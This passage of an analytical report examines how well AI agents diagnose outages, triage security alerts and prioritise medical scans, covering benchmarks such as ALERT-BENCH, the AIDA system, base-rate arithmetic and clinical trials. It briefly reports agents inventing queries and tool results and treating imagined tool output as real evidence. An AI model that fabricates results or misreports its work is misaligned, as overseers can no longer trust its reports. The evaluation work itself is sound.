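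The researchers graded three models by hand, but they scored GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, only with automatic measures of how closely its text resembled the published cause. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 on most of these measures, but they are a poor guide to which model is right more often.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. In Tran and colleagues' test, a model's diagnosis was a failure of the file-upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well, although it mostly restates the symptom and lists common causes.

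It did so because the automatic measures count shared words and phrases or compare meanings word by word, and the prediction and the published cause both mention users and file uploads. Descriptions of causes also tend to follow the pattern "A happened because of B", where A is the symptom. A model can copy A from the ticket, get B wrong and still produce a similar sentence. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, every model averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for its top-ranked cause on each company's reports. The graders accepted about a quarter of the answers they checked, so reading those scores as "about 80% accurate" would greatly overstate how often the models were right.

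A different score can mislead in tests that ask whether something is wrong at all. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, gave models short extracts from system logs, half of which contained a fault. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of real faults that the model flags (recall). A program that flags every extract has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is:

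2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The two models in the main test, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, had average F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.64. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.70 in a single run with similar past incidents added to its prompt. Scores like these could come from a useful detector or from one that flags nearly everything, so Patel and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model raises a flag. At a base rate of 1%, a program that flags everything would score about 0.02.

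Each model also had to write a one-sentence root cause for every extract, but the researchers did not score these sentences, so the test does not measure how often the explanations were right. However, a model that flags a healthy extract will usually have to make up a reason.

### Sixteen reasoning failures

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents go wrong, which accuracy figures don't show. In a simplified task, models received a set of alerts from one fault, plus a map of the system or tools for exploring it, and proposed three possible causes in order of likelihood. Across 48,000 runs, the researchers tested six open models that a company could run on its own machines: Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen 3 (4B and 32B), Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They identified sixteen recurring failures.

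| Kind of failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | cites evidence that doesn't exist; puts a cause after its effect; claims a causal link that nothing supports; relies on weak evidence; settles on one explanation too early; commits a logical fallacy; contradicts itself |
| Root cause analysis | misreads a measurement; blames the component that reported the symptom; blames one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; picks evidence arbitrarily |
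| Procedure | keeps a belief that later evidence contradicts; treats an imagined tool result as real; speculates at length instead of checking; repeats itself without progress; makes an arithmetic mistake |

The agent at Grafana Labs that invented its queries and results is an example of an imagined tool result. Such failures occurred about five times per investigation in the study. GPT-5 labelled a sample of 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers checked 30 of its results and largely agreed with them.

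The model was at least 45% less likely to be right when it showed any one of four failures: settling on one explanation too early, repeating itself without making progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, or keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. These failures may not have caused the wrong answers, because a difficult fault could make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly.

The best model that Riddell and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 (32B), put the right cause first in 31% of cases on one test system and in at most 3.5% on the other, Online Boutique. GLM-5.1 reached 78% on the same application in Cloud-OpsBench, but Riddell's faults were mostly overloads and network problems, which Cloud-OpsBench rates as hard, and the models were weaker. On the hard Online Boutique faults in Cloud-OpsBench, Qwen3-14B was right in 8% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 1%, so the two studies are fairly consistent.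 Riddell and colleagues tested no proprietary model on the diagnoses themselves, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best models now available would do.

Removing the traces, which record how requests pass between services, often improved the models' answers. The traces produced many noisy alerts, and the models focused on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

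### How correlation passes for cause

In one example that Riddell and colleagues use to define these failures, a log records a background save starting at 12:20. (A background save copies a database's memory to disk while the database keeps running.) Memory and disk activity had been abnormal since 12:15, but the model concludes that the save caused the abnormal activity.

The save cannot have caused something that began five minutes earlier. The mistake is understandable, because saving uses memory and disk and the events happened within minutes of each other. A tool that groups alerts would be right to put them together.

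If the save had started at 12:10 instead, the order would fit, but the save still might not be the cause. A surge in traffic could have both filled the memory and triggered the save, since some databases save automatically after a set number of changes. An agent could check whether traffic rose first and whether memory use also jumped during earlier saves. If the last fifty saves passed without trouble, the save alone is a poor explanation.

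All of these checks need only read access. The most direct test would be to turn off the saves and see whether the problem stops, but a read-only agent can't do that. It has to rely on whatever comparisons it can find in past data, or ask a person to run the experiment. Being unable to act therefore limits the quality of a diagnosis as well as the speed of a repair.

Agents also mistake the place where a symptom appears for the place where the fault began. For example, a web service logs an error from a service it depends on, and the model names the web service as the cause because the message is in the web service's log. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar mistake when they first suspected Workers KV.

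An agent can even create its own misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection using the wrong port number. The connection really did fail, and the agent could then treat the failure as a symptom of the outage. A link to that query would show a genuine result, so the reader would have to check the port number as well as the outcome. (Text that an attacker plants in a log is a different problem, because there the evidence itself is false.)

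### What a summary leaves out

A diagnosis usually makes one main claim, which the repair will often confirm or refute. A summary makes many claims and leaves out most of its source, so it can include details that aren't in the source or omit something important.

Inventions and omissions need to be counted separately. To find inventions, a grader checks whether the source supports each statement in the summary. Finding omissions takes longer and requires more judgement, because the grader has to decide what matters in the source and then look for it in the summary.

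A single error rate would not distinguish omissions from false statements. Suppose a patient's record contains twenty facts that the next doctor needs. One summary includes ten of them and nothing false, while another includes nineteen and one invented fact. The first may be more dangerous, even though everything in it is correct, if it leaves out an allergy to penicillin.

None of the benchmarks above counts omissions and inventions in summaries this way, and their figures for diagnoses don't apply to summaries. Summarising a text should be easier than finding a hidden fault, since the answer is already in the source. The diagnoses in CloudIR-Bench also depended on summaries, because the models were given only GPT-4.1's condensed version of each incident. Tran and colleagues attribute many of the invented repairs to summaries that contained too little information.

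The condensed version of the file-upload incident leaves out that the failures were intermittent, a detail given in the published cause. It states that customers could not attach files and that the problem affected all users, and it mentions twice that they could still open support cases. The researchers may have removed the detail when they cut sentences that gave away the cause, so the omission is not necessarily GPT-4.1's fault. The detail would have been useful because intermittent failures suggest a cause that varies between requests, such as which server handles them, and make a completely broken database less likely.

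An omission from a summary is harder to notice than an invention because it leaves no statement for the reader to doubt and look up. The reader can follow every link and confirm every statement and still not learn the missing fact. The only way to find it is to open the source, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

A checklist can catch some omissions. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents one for the reports that security operations centres write about alerts, based on thirteen published guidelines and interviews with fifteen practitioners. Its criteria include a clearly stated conclusion, a description of the effect on the business and concrete next steps. A reader can easily see that a report has no section on business impact, but a section that lists only two of the three servers affected by an attack still looks complete.

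Okada and colleagues also built a system in which a language model grades reports against the checklist, and found that it reflected experienced practitioners' judgement better than earlier automatic methods did. It grades the finished report without comparing it with the original logs, so it can't detect the third server either. Ordinary software can check that a summary includes every item from a structured list, such as affected machines or a patient's medicines. This check doesn't work for free text, such as an engineer's notes or a doctor's letter, because there is no such list to compare the summary with.

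## Can it be trusted to decide which alerts people see?

An alert that a triage system dismisses may never reach a person, whereas a fact missing from a summary is still in the source, where someone may find it later.

In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, the first stage of triage either closes each alert or escalates it for deeper analysis. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that nobody may review a closed alert, so an attack behind it can continue undetected. Escalating a harmless alert only wastes an analyst's time.

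A system called read-only can still dismiss alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype whose software limits it to "read-only actions", yet it decides whether to escalate or close each alert. It was right about all six alerts in its test, but six are too few to show much about its reliability.

### Ranking, annotating and closing

A triage system can rank alerts, annotate them or close them, and a mistake has different consequences in each case.

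Suppose 500 alerts arrive during a shift and the analysts have time for 100. If the system ranks a real attack 40th when it should be first, someone still reads the alert, but later. If it ranks the attack 400th, nobody reaches it during that shift, but the alert stays open and an analyst who searches for related activity can still find it. A system that only annotates alerts doesn't change their order, but a busy analyst may accept a wrong note, such as "probably the nightly backup", without checking. A system that closes the alert removes it from the queue, so an analyst can find the mistake only by searching closed alerts.

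Some products already close alerts. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can read security data and has one further permission, "Alerts (manage)". When it concludes that an alert is a false positive, it labels and resolves it. It leaves alerts it considers malicious open for an analyst, and records an explanation for every verdict. Its triage of cloud and identity alerts is still in preview, but it already handles emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false positives, so closing them saves analysts a lot of reading. However, the same management permission also lets the agent hide a real attack if it mistakes it for a false positive.

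### Five ways to investigate 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to measure how often agents make that mistake. They replayed four days of recorded logs into Wazuh, an open-source tool of the kind SOCs use to collect and search security data. During those days an attacker searched a web server for hidden directories, scanned its WordPress software for weaknesses, probed other services and gained administrator rights on a machine. The test used 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless.

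An agent received one alert at a time and had to escalate or dismiss it. It could first search for related alerts, follow an IP address or user name through the logs, count alerts by type and look for unusual patterns. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts dismissed, out of 225 |
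|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | chooses each search after seeing the previous result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |

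(The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other figures that Tsegai and colleagues report.)

Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest approach did best and processed the least text, about 5,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and did worst.

The approaches often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one caught each of the other 199, so the necessary evidence was usually available. A SOC could run all five and escalate anything that any of them flagged. That would have caught 88% of these attack alerts, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms and required five investigations per alert.

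Missing 40% of the alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks, because all 225 alerts came from one campaign. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, probably enough to make an analyst look further. Real attacks can also set off many alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct a November 2021 break-in at a US supercomputing centre that set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them after the attacker was inside. But a careful attacker may trigger only one or two alerts, and then a single wrong dismissal can hide the whole attack.

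### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

The agents treated empty search results as a sign that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can miss a real attack because the agent chose too short a time window or searched for a web address that the attacker requested only once.

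Dismissing alerts after finding no records looks better than it is because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, 1,148 dismissals followed investigations that found no records, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct. But 82% of alerts in the test were harmless, so finding nothing was hardly any evidence that an alert was safe to close.

Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise, which could explain part of the difference. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, escalating 85 and 79 of them. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found no records.

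The second problem was that self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and spoiling 79 correct answers. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reversed many correct escalations, and the attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records since its original verdict and had only reinterpreted the ones it had.

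Finally, the agents didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. A dismissal should require stronger evidence, because an analyst reviews escalated alerts and can correct mistakes. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by no more than 25% in any of the five approaches, and four of them found fewer records before dismissing. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.68 successful searches before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

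### AIDA: a proposer, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these problems. It divides the work between several agents, which share an evidence record that they can add to but never overwrite.

1. The Strategist decides what to search for, and ordinary software runs the searches. An empty result goes into the record as a gap in the evidence.
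2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs both sides. It can escalate, dismiss or ask for another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

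The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

In one case, the alert reported a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and concluded, with a confidence of 0.95, that a script was using stolen credentials. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no connection from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

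On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and catching every attack would have required sending at least 18.0%. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The debate explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but in all 31 cases the Strategist had recommended escalating a harmless alert, so the Judge never corrected a decision to dismiss a real attack. It also never requested another round of searches when the system ran on GPT-4.1.

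In a test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Adding the other agents raised precision from 91% to 98% but used more than five times as much text. This also suggests that the lower miss rate comes mainly from the Strategist's instructions and the way it handles evidence. The instructions state that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm and that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless. They also direct the Strategist to try different searches when the first ones find little. AIDA made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

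### Two rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts

The main comparison covers a single scenario, in which two detection rules for failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Neither rule fired on anything harmless in this sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures.

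Nobody could have known in advance which two rules to pick, and on another network harmless faulty requests would set off the same rules. But a test in which such a crude filter can do best is weak evidence of how well an agent would recognise more varied attacks. Only five attack alerts came from the attacker probing other services or gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, though an attacker with administrator rights is more serious than one scanning a website.

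The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They then tested the finished system on a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Among 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 that came from attacks and raised two false alarms. It missed one attack alert because it searched for a web address that appeared only in that alert, and all three agents accepted the result as sufficient. This is encouraging, but both scenarios belong to the same family of recordings, and AIDA could still be misled by searches that returned almost nothing.

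Performance also depends on the model. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts. A SOC that switches to a cheaper model would have to repeat the tests.

### 97 attacks among 1,270 escalations

In ALERT-BENCH, AIDA's escalations were right 95% of the time. They would be right far less often in most SOCs, where a much smaller share of alerts are real threats.

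AIDA caught 218 of 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, of which 100 come from attacks, and the system makes mistakes at the same rates:

- Attack alerts escalated: 100 × 218/225 ≈ 97
- Harmless alerts escalated: 99,900 × 12/1,022 ≈ 1,170

Analysts would receive about 1,270 alerts, of which one in 13 is real.

Real base rates can be even lower. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the supercomputing centre's SOC, which received 24,000 to 134,000 a day, and found that only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include 10 associated with successful attacks, and about one escalation in 120 would be real.

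The base rate depends on what a SOC counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues attributed at least 27% of the alerts to failed attempts, and much of the activity that ALERT-BENCH counts as attacks is scanning. A team that wants to know about every scan has a much higher base rate than one that cares only about break-ins, but also far more alerts to read.

A more cautious system would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated only about one harmless alert in the test. At the same rates, it would send analysts about 60 of the 100 attack alerts and roughly 100 harmless ones, though the second figure is very rough because it is based on one false alarm. AIDA would find 37 more attack alerts but also produce about 1,070 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the analysts can examine properly.

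If each escalation took ten minutes to check, 1,270 of them would take about 212 hours, or more than 26 eight-hour shifts. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied has nine members, so if all 100,000 alerts arrived in a single day, its staff could not check every escalation that day, even though the AI had closed nearly 99% of the alerts.

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention, which Google also warns of among engineers who get too many pages. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by the false-positive rate, by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and by how much analysts' accuracy falls over a shift. The paper reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity, or rely too much on a tool's severity scores.

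Because of these shortcuts, false alarms lead analysts to miss real attacks. If analysts who are used to harmless escalations wrongly dismiss one in five of the real ones, they will miss 19 of the 97 attack alerts that AIDA found, while AIDA missed only three. Tuning a system to miss as few attacks as possible can therefore increase the number that the SOC as a whole misses.

More accurate detection rules would remove only some of the noise. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that SOC staff attribute most false positives to "benign triggers", where the rule correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps on purpose for an old application. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied. An agent needs to know the explanation to dismiss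 such an alert safely. AIDA could not look up approved maintenance or the purpose of a machine, though Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding tools for this.

Some advertised figures are as uninformative as overall accuracy when attacks are rare. The security company Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage. If this means the system closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, a program that closed every alert would score 100%. If it means 99.93% of the closed alerts are harmless, the same program would score 99.9% in the example above and 99.99% at the base rate Yang and colleagues measured. Under either reading, the figure doesn't show how many attacks the system closed.

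### Few results from working SOCs

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening security alerts, published between 2015 and 2026. Only nine had evidence from real SOC data or a working deployment, and six of those were peer-reviewed tests of a system. Members of the review team had co-written four of the six. The other 78 studies relied on public benchmarks, simulations or very limited data. Only one of the 87 tested its system in more than one environment. This is a serious gap because a model can learn the quirks of one network, such as a scanner that is always harmless there, and fail on another.

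The largest field result on closing alerts automatically comes from a classifier that is not a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes its use at Sophos, a company that runs security monitoring for other organisations. The classifier learns from what analysts did with similar alerts. For instance, if an analyst has just marked a user account as compromised, it scores new alerts about that account as more likely to need investigation. It closes alerts with low enough scores and ranks the rest. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

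Even that low rate can mean thousands of mistakes. In the data the researchers used to develop the system, analysts had selected 13% of alerts for investigation. If 13% of the 3.1 million alerts also deserved investigation, and the system closed 1.36% of those, it wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. Each investigation contained about five alerts on average, so in many cases a related alert probably still reached an analyst.

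Two of the three researchers work for Sophos. Their system learns to predict analysts' decisions, so it can copy analysts' mistakes. If it dismisses an attack that analysts would also have dismissed, that may not count as a miss.

People also mishandle alerts. In the data breach at the retailer Target, security tools raised alerts in time, but the SOC did not act on them. An AI that misses some attacks could still be an improvement on a tired team. Microsoft (2026) claims that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product. Tsegai and colleagues did not have analysts triage the same alerts, so ALERT-BENCH can't show whether AI does better than people.

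A SOC that lets AI close alerts will find it hard to measure how often the AI closes alerts from real attacks. In the example above, AIDA would close about 98,730 alerts, including three from attacks. If analysts reviewed 1,000 of the closed alerts at random, they would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of the three, so they could conclude almost nothing from finding none. The SOC would learn more by staging attacks on its own network and checking which of the resulting alerts AIDA closes.

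## How much time does reporting save when people must still act?

Google ran an A/B test comparing similar incidents with and without Incident Hypothesis, an AI system that only reports. The single lead it provided was enough to reduce the mean time to mitigate by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. At that rate, an outage that would have lasted an hour would last about 54 minutes.

They don't report how many incidents the test covered or how uncertain the estimate is, and they work for the company that built the tool. Still, theirs is one of the few figures for a reporting tool in live operations that come from a controlled comparison. Finding the cause is only part of handling an incident, which may be why a tool that can name the cause within minutes produced a saving of only 10%.

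### The most that a diagnosis can save

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent gives an example in which the investigation takes five minutes and the fix takes ten. During those ten minutes an engineer opens the cloud portal, finds the right resource, clicks through the confirmation dialogs, waits for the operation to finish and checks that it worked.

If an AI system made the diagnosis instantly, the incident would take ten minutes instead of fifteen, so even a perfect reporting tool could save at most a third of the time. A tool that halved the investigation would save 2.5 minutes, or a sixth. In general:

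time saved = investigation's share of the incident × the fraction of the investigation that the tool removes

Microsoft uses the example to argue for letting its agent carry out fixes, and the numbers are only illustrative. Investigation can take up a much larger share of a real incident. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, the team took about 129 minutes from the first error pages to become confident of the trigger, and the worldwide fix came 53 minutes later. An instant, convincing diagnosis could have saved up to 70% of the total.

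The formula also shows why a large time saving in one stage is a smaller percentage of the whole incident. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with Microsoft's AI assistant finished a set of tasks 29.79% faster and 34.53% more accurately. Shortening the five-minute investigation by 30% would save 1.5 minutes out of fifteen, or 10%. This matches Google's result only by coincidence, since Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how much of a typical incident is spent on investigation. The gain also varies with the task. In Bono and Xu's study, the assistant reduced the time participants took to write free-form answers by 61%.

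The formula leaves out time saved before anyone is at a keyboard. The Kiro agent took 13 minutes to diagnose the problem, which delayed nobody if the engineer needed that long to wake up and log in.

### Two larger figures, from tools that do more

Google reports a much bigger saving for its Investigation Dashboards, which gather the evidence for an incident on one screen. They reduced the mean time to mitigate by roughly 44%, but that figure covers only "supported incidents". Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define the term. It probably means incidents that the dashboards' specialised checks cover, and these are likely to be more familiar failures than the rest. If a quarter of all incidents were supported and took as long to mitigate as the others, a 44% saving on them would reduce the overall average by only 11%.

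The dashboards also let an engineer launch the repair from a playbook on the same screen once they identify a cause with high confidence. This shortens the fix as well as the investigation, so the limit on what faster diagnosis can save doesn't apply. If incident time were divided as it was at Microsoft, a tool that only reports couldn't reach 44%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also don't say that they measured the 44% in an A/B test, so the two figures don't show that dashboards are four times as useful as a hypothesis.

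The software company Figma claims an even larger saving. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* reports that Figma's security agents investigate alerts by searching past cases and the audit logs of more than 100 systems, and that they resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. The figure comes from Matthew Sullivan and Brad Girardeau, who worked on security at Figma. InfoQ does not give the number of alerts, a comparison group or a definition of a complex alert, so the 70% is best treated as the team's own estimate.

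The saving also comes from more than reporting. According to tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*, the agents also write code to fix what they find and open pull requests (proposals to change a codebase). The pull requests are drafts by default, so a person still has to finish the job, but reviewing a fix is usually quicker than writing one.

Figma's on-call pages also fell by 20% because the agents lowered the severity of some alerts. Engineers are interrupted less often, but whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the downgraded alerts pointed to real problems. InfoQ doesn't report that number.

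### An X-ray report 13 hours sooner

Medicine has larger trials with published designs. In radiology, AI can move suspicious scans to the front of the queue while a doctor or a specially trained radiographer still reads each one, which is close to read-only triage. Hospitals record the date of every later step, so researchers can check whether an earlier report leads to earlier treatment.

The LungIMPACT trial tested AI prioritisation at five English hospital trusts, using chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software notified staff of X-rays it classified as abnormal so that they could read those first. On the other days, it did not prioritise any X-rays. Readers could see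 the software's marks on the images in both groups, so the trial tested only the effect of reading order.

| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | AI-flagged X-rays first |
|---|---|---|
| report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

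(The CT figure is longer than the one for diagnosis because it includes many scans that patients had later for other reasons. Among CT scans done within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups.)

Only the time to the report changed by more than chance could explain. A diagnosis took about 46 days, and the report accounted for roughly two of them, so reading every X-ray instantly would have shortened the time to diagnosis by about 4%. The 13 hours actually saved come to just over 1%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten days, which faster reading alone could not have produced.

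The trial included 558 patients with lung cancer, too few to rule out a moderate effect on the time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The result for CT scans is more precise because it is based on 13,347 scans, and it rules out a saving of more than about 7%.

Most of the delay came after the report. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, although national guidance allows 72 hours after a suspicious X-ray. When the software set the order in which X-rays were read, 88 patients had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, compared with 84 when it didn't. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests.

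An earlier trial without AI supports this explanation. In Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, radiographers read X-rays immediately and could send patients straight for a CT the same day, so the hospitals had changed what happened after the report as well as when it arrived. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, according to the LungIMPACT paper, but the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

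Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals could combine the two by having a person check every flagged X-ray immediately and start follow-up tests if they confirm the finding. This would create a lot of work. The software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81%.

Patients with cancer waited longer for a diagnosis when the software flagged their X-ray but the human reader called it normal. The median wait for these 53 patients was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of these cancers may have been too faint for any careful reader to act on, and the researchers knew of only a few definite errors. But if readers could learn which flags to take seriously, those patients might be diagnosed weeks earlier, a far larger gain than reordering the queue could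 give them.

### Eleven minutes in stroke care

AI alerts shortened the time to treatment in a stroke trial where a team was ready to act on them. When a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, doctors can often remove it by thrombectomy, passing a thin tube through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. The longer the blockage lasts, the worse patients tend to recover.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied 243 patients who had a thrombectomy at four stroke centres around Houston. The centres switched on the software one after another, in random order except that the academic centre went last. The software checked each scan for a blocked artery, usually produced a result in under five minutes, and alerted the whole stroke team by phone. Team members could view the images and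 message each other in the same app.

The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from a median of about 100, after adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity. Nearly all of the saving, 9.8 minutes, came between the start of the first scan and the procedure. During this period someone has to notice the blockage, and then neurologists, anaesthetists, imaging staff and porters have to prepare. An early alert lets them prepare at the same time.

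The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging app. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also suggest that staff may have worked faster because their coworkers could now see when each alert arrived. A hospital that bought only the detection software might therefore save less than eleven minutes.

The alerts made no clear difference to how soon patients received a clot-dissolving drug. Patients were already getting it a median of 30 minutes after arrival, so there was little delay to remove. The trial also found no difference in how many patients could live independently after 90 days, though it was too small to detect a modest one. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but the researchers had no clear explanation, and saving eleven minutes seems unlikely to account for such a large drop.

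*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a Swedish study of 970 patients, found a similar saving with different software. The median time from the first scan to the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning to use the software, and to 35 afterwards. This is weaker evidence because it compares periods before and after the software was introduced, and stroke centres are always trying to get faster in other ways.

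The Houston alert shortened a stage that took up most of the wait, and the people and equipment for the next step were available. In the English X-ray trial, the stage that was shortened took up about a twentieth of the wait, and patients then joined another queue.

The same software can save time in one queue and not in another. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found that when AI moved head scans with suspected brain bleeding up the list, doctors looked at them significantly sooner for outpatients and inpatients, but not for emergency patients, whose scans were presumably near the front of the queue already.

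This may be why published results vary so much. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Saving that much time is possible only when scans would otherwise wait that long. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, cites a study in which AI triage of brain bleeds did not speed up radiology reports.

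### When the investigation is most of the work

Security analysts could gain more from reporting than on-call engineers do, because most security alerts are harmless and need no repair. The analyst gathers evidence, decides that nothing is wrong and closes the ticket, so investigation can take nearly all the time spent on an alert.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes alert investigation at a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for about 14 months. For a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside address was known to be malicious, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, then matched that machine's address to a device and the device to a person. Each result went into the next search, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Judging whether the alert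 was real took only a small part of the time.

The researchers built a read-only AI companion that does these lookups and drafts a report. Experienced analysts could use it on real tickets for four months, and they reused its output in more than 90% of cases. It saved the heaviest users an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket.

That estimate is probably too high for a typical analyst. The researchers compared recorded times with analysts' recollections of how long manual work took, and ran no controlled experiment. Analysts also chose whether to use the tool, so the heaviest users were probably those it helped most.

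Analysts also have to check the output, because they remain responsible for closing the ticket. Suppose a manual investigation takes ten minutes and checking the AI's report takes seven. If the report is right 60% of the time, and the analyst has to start again whenever it is wrong, the average ticket takes:

7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11 minutes

The analyst would be faster without the AI. If the report is right 92% of the time, the average falls to 7.8 minutes. If the check takes only two minutes, even the less accurate tool brings the average down to six. (This assumes that the check always reveals a mistake and that a wrong report contains nothing useful.)

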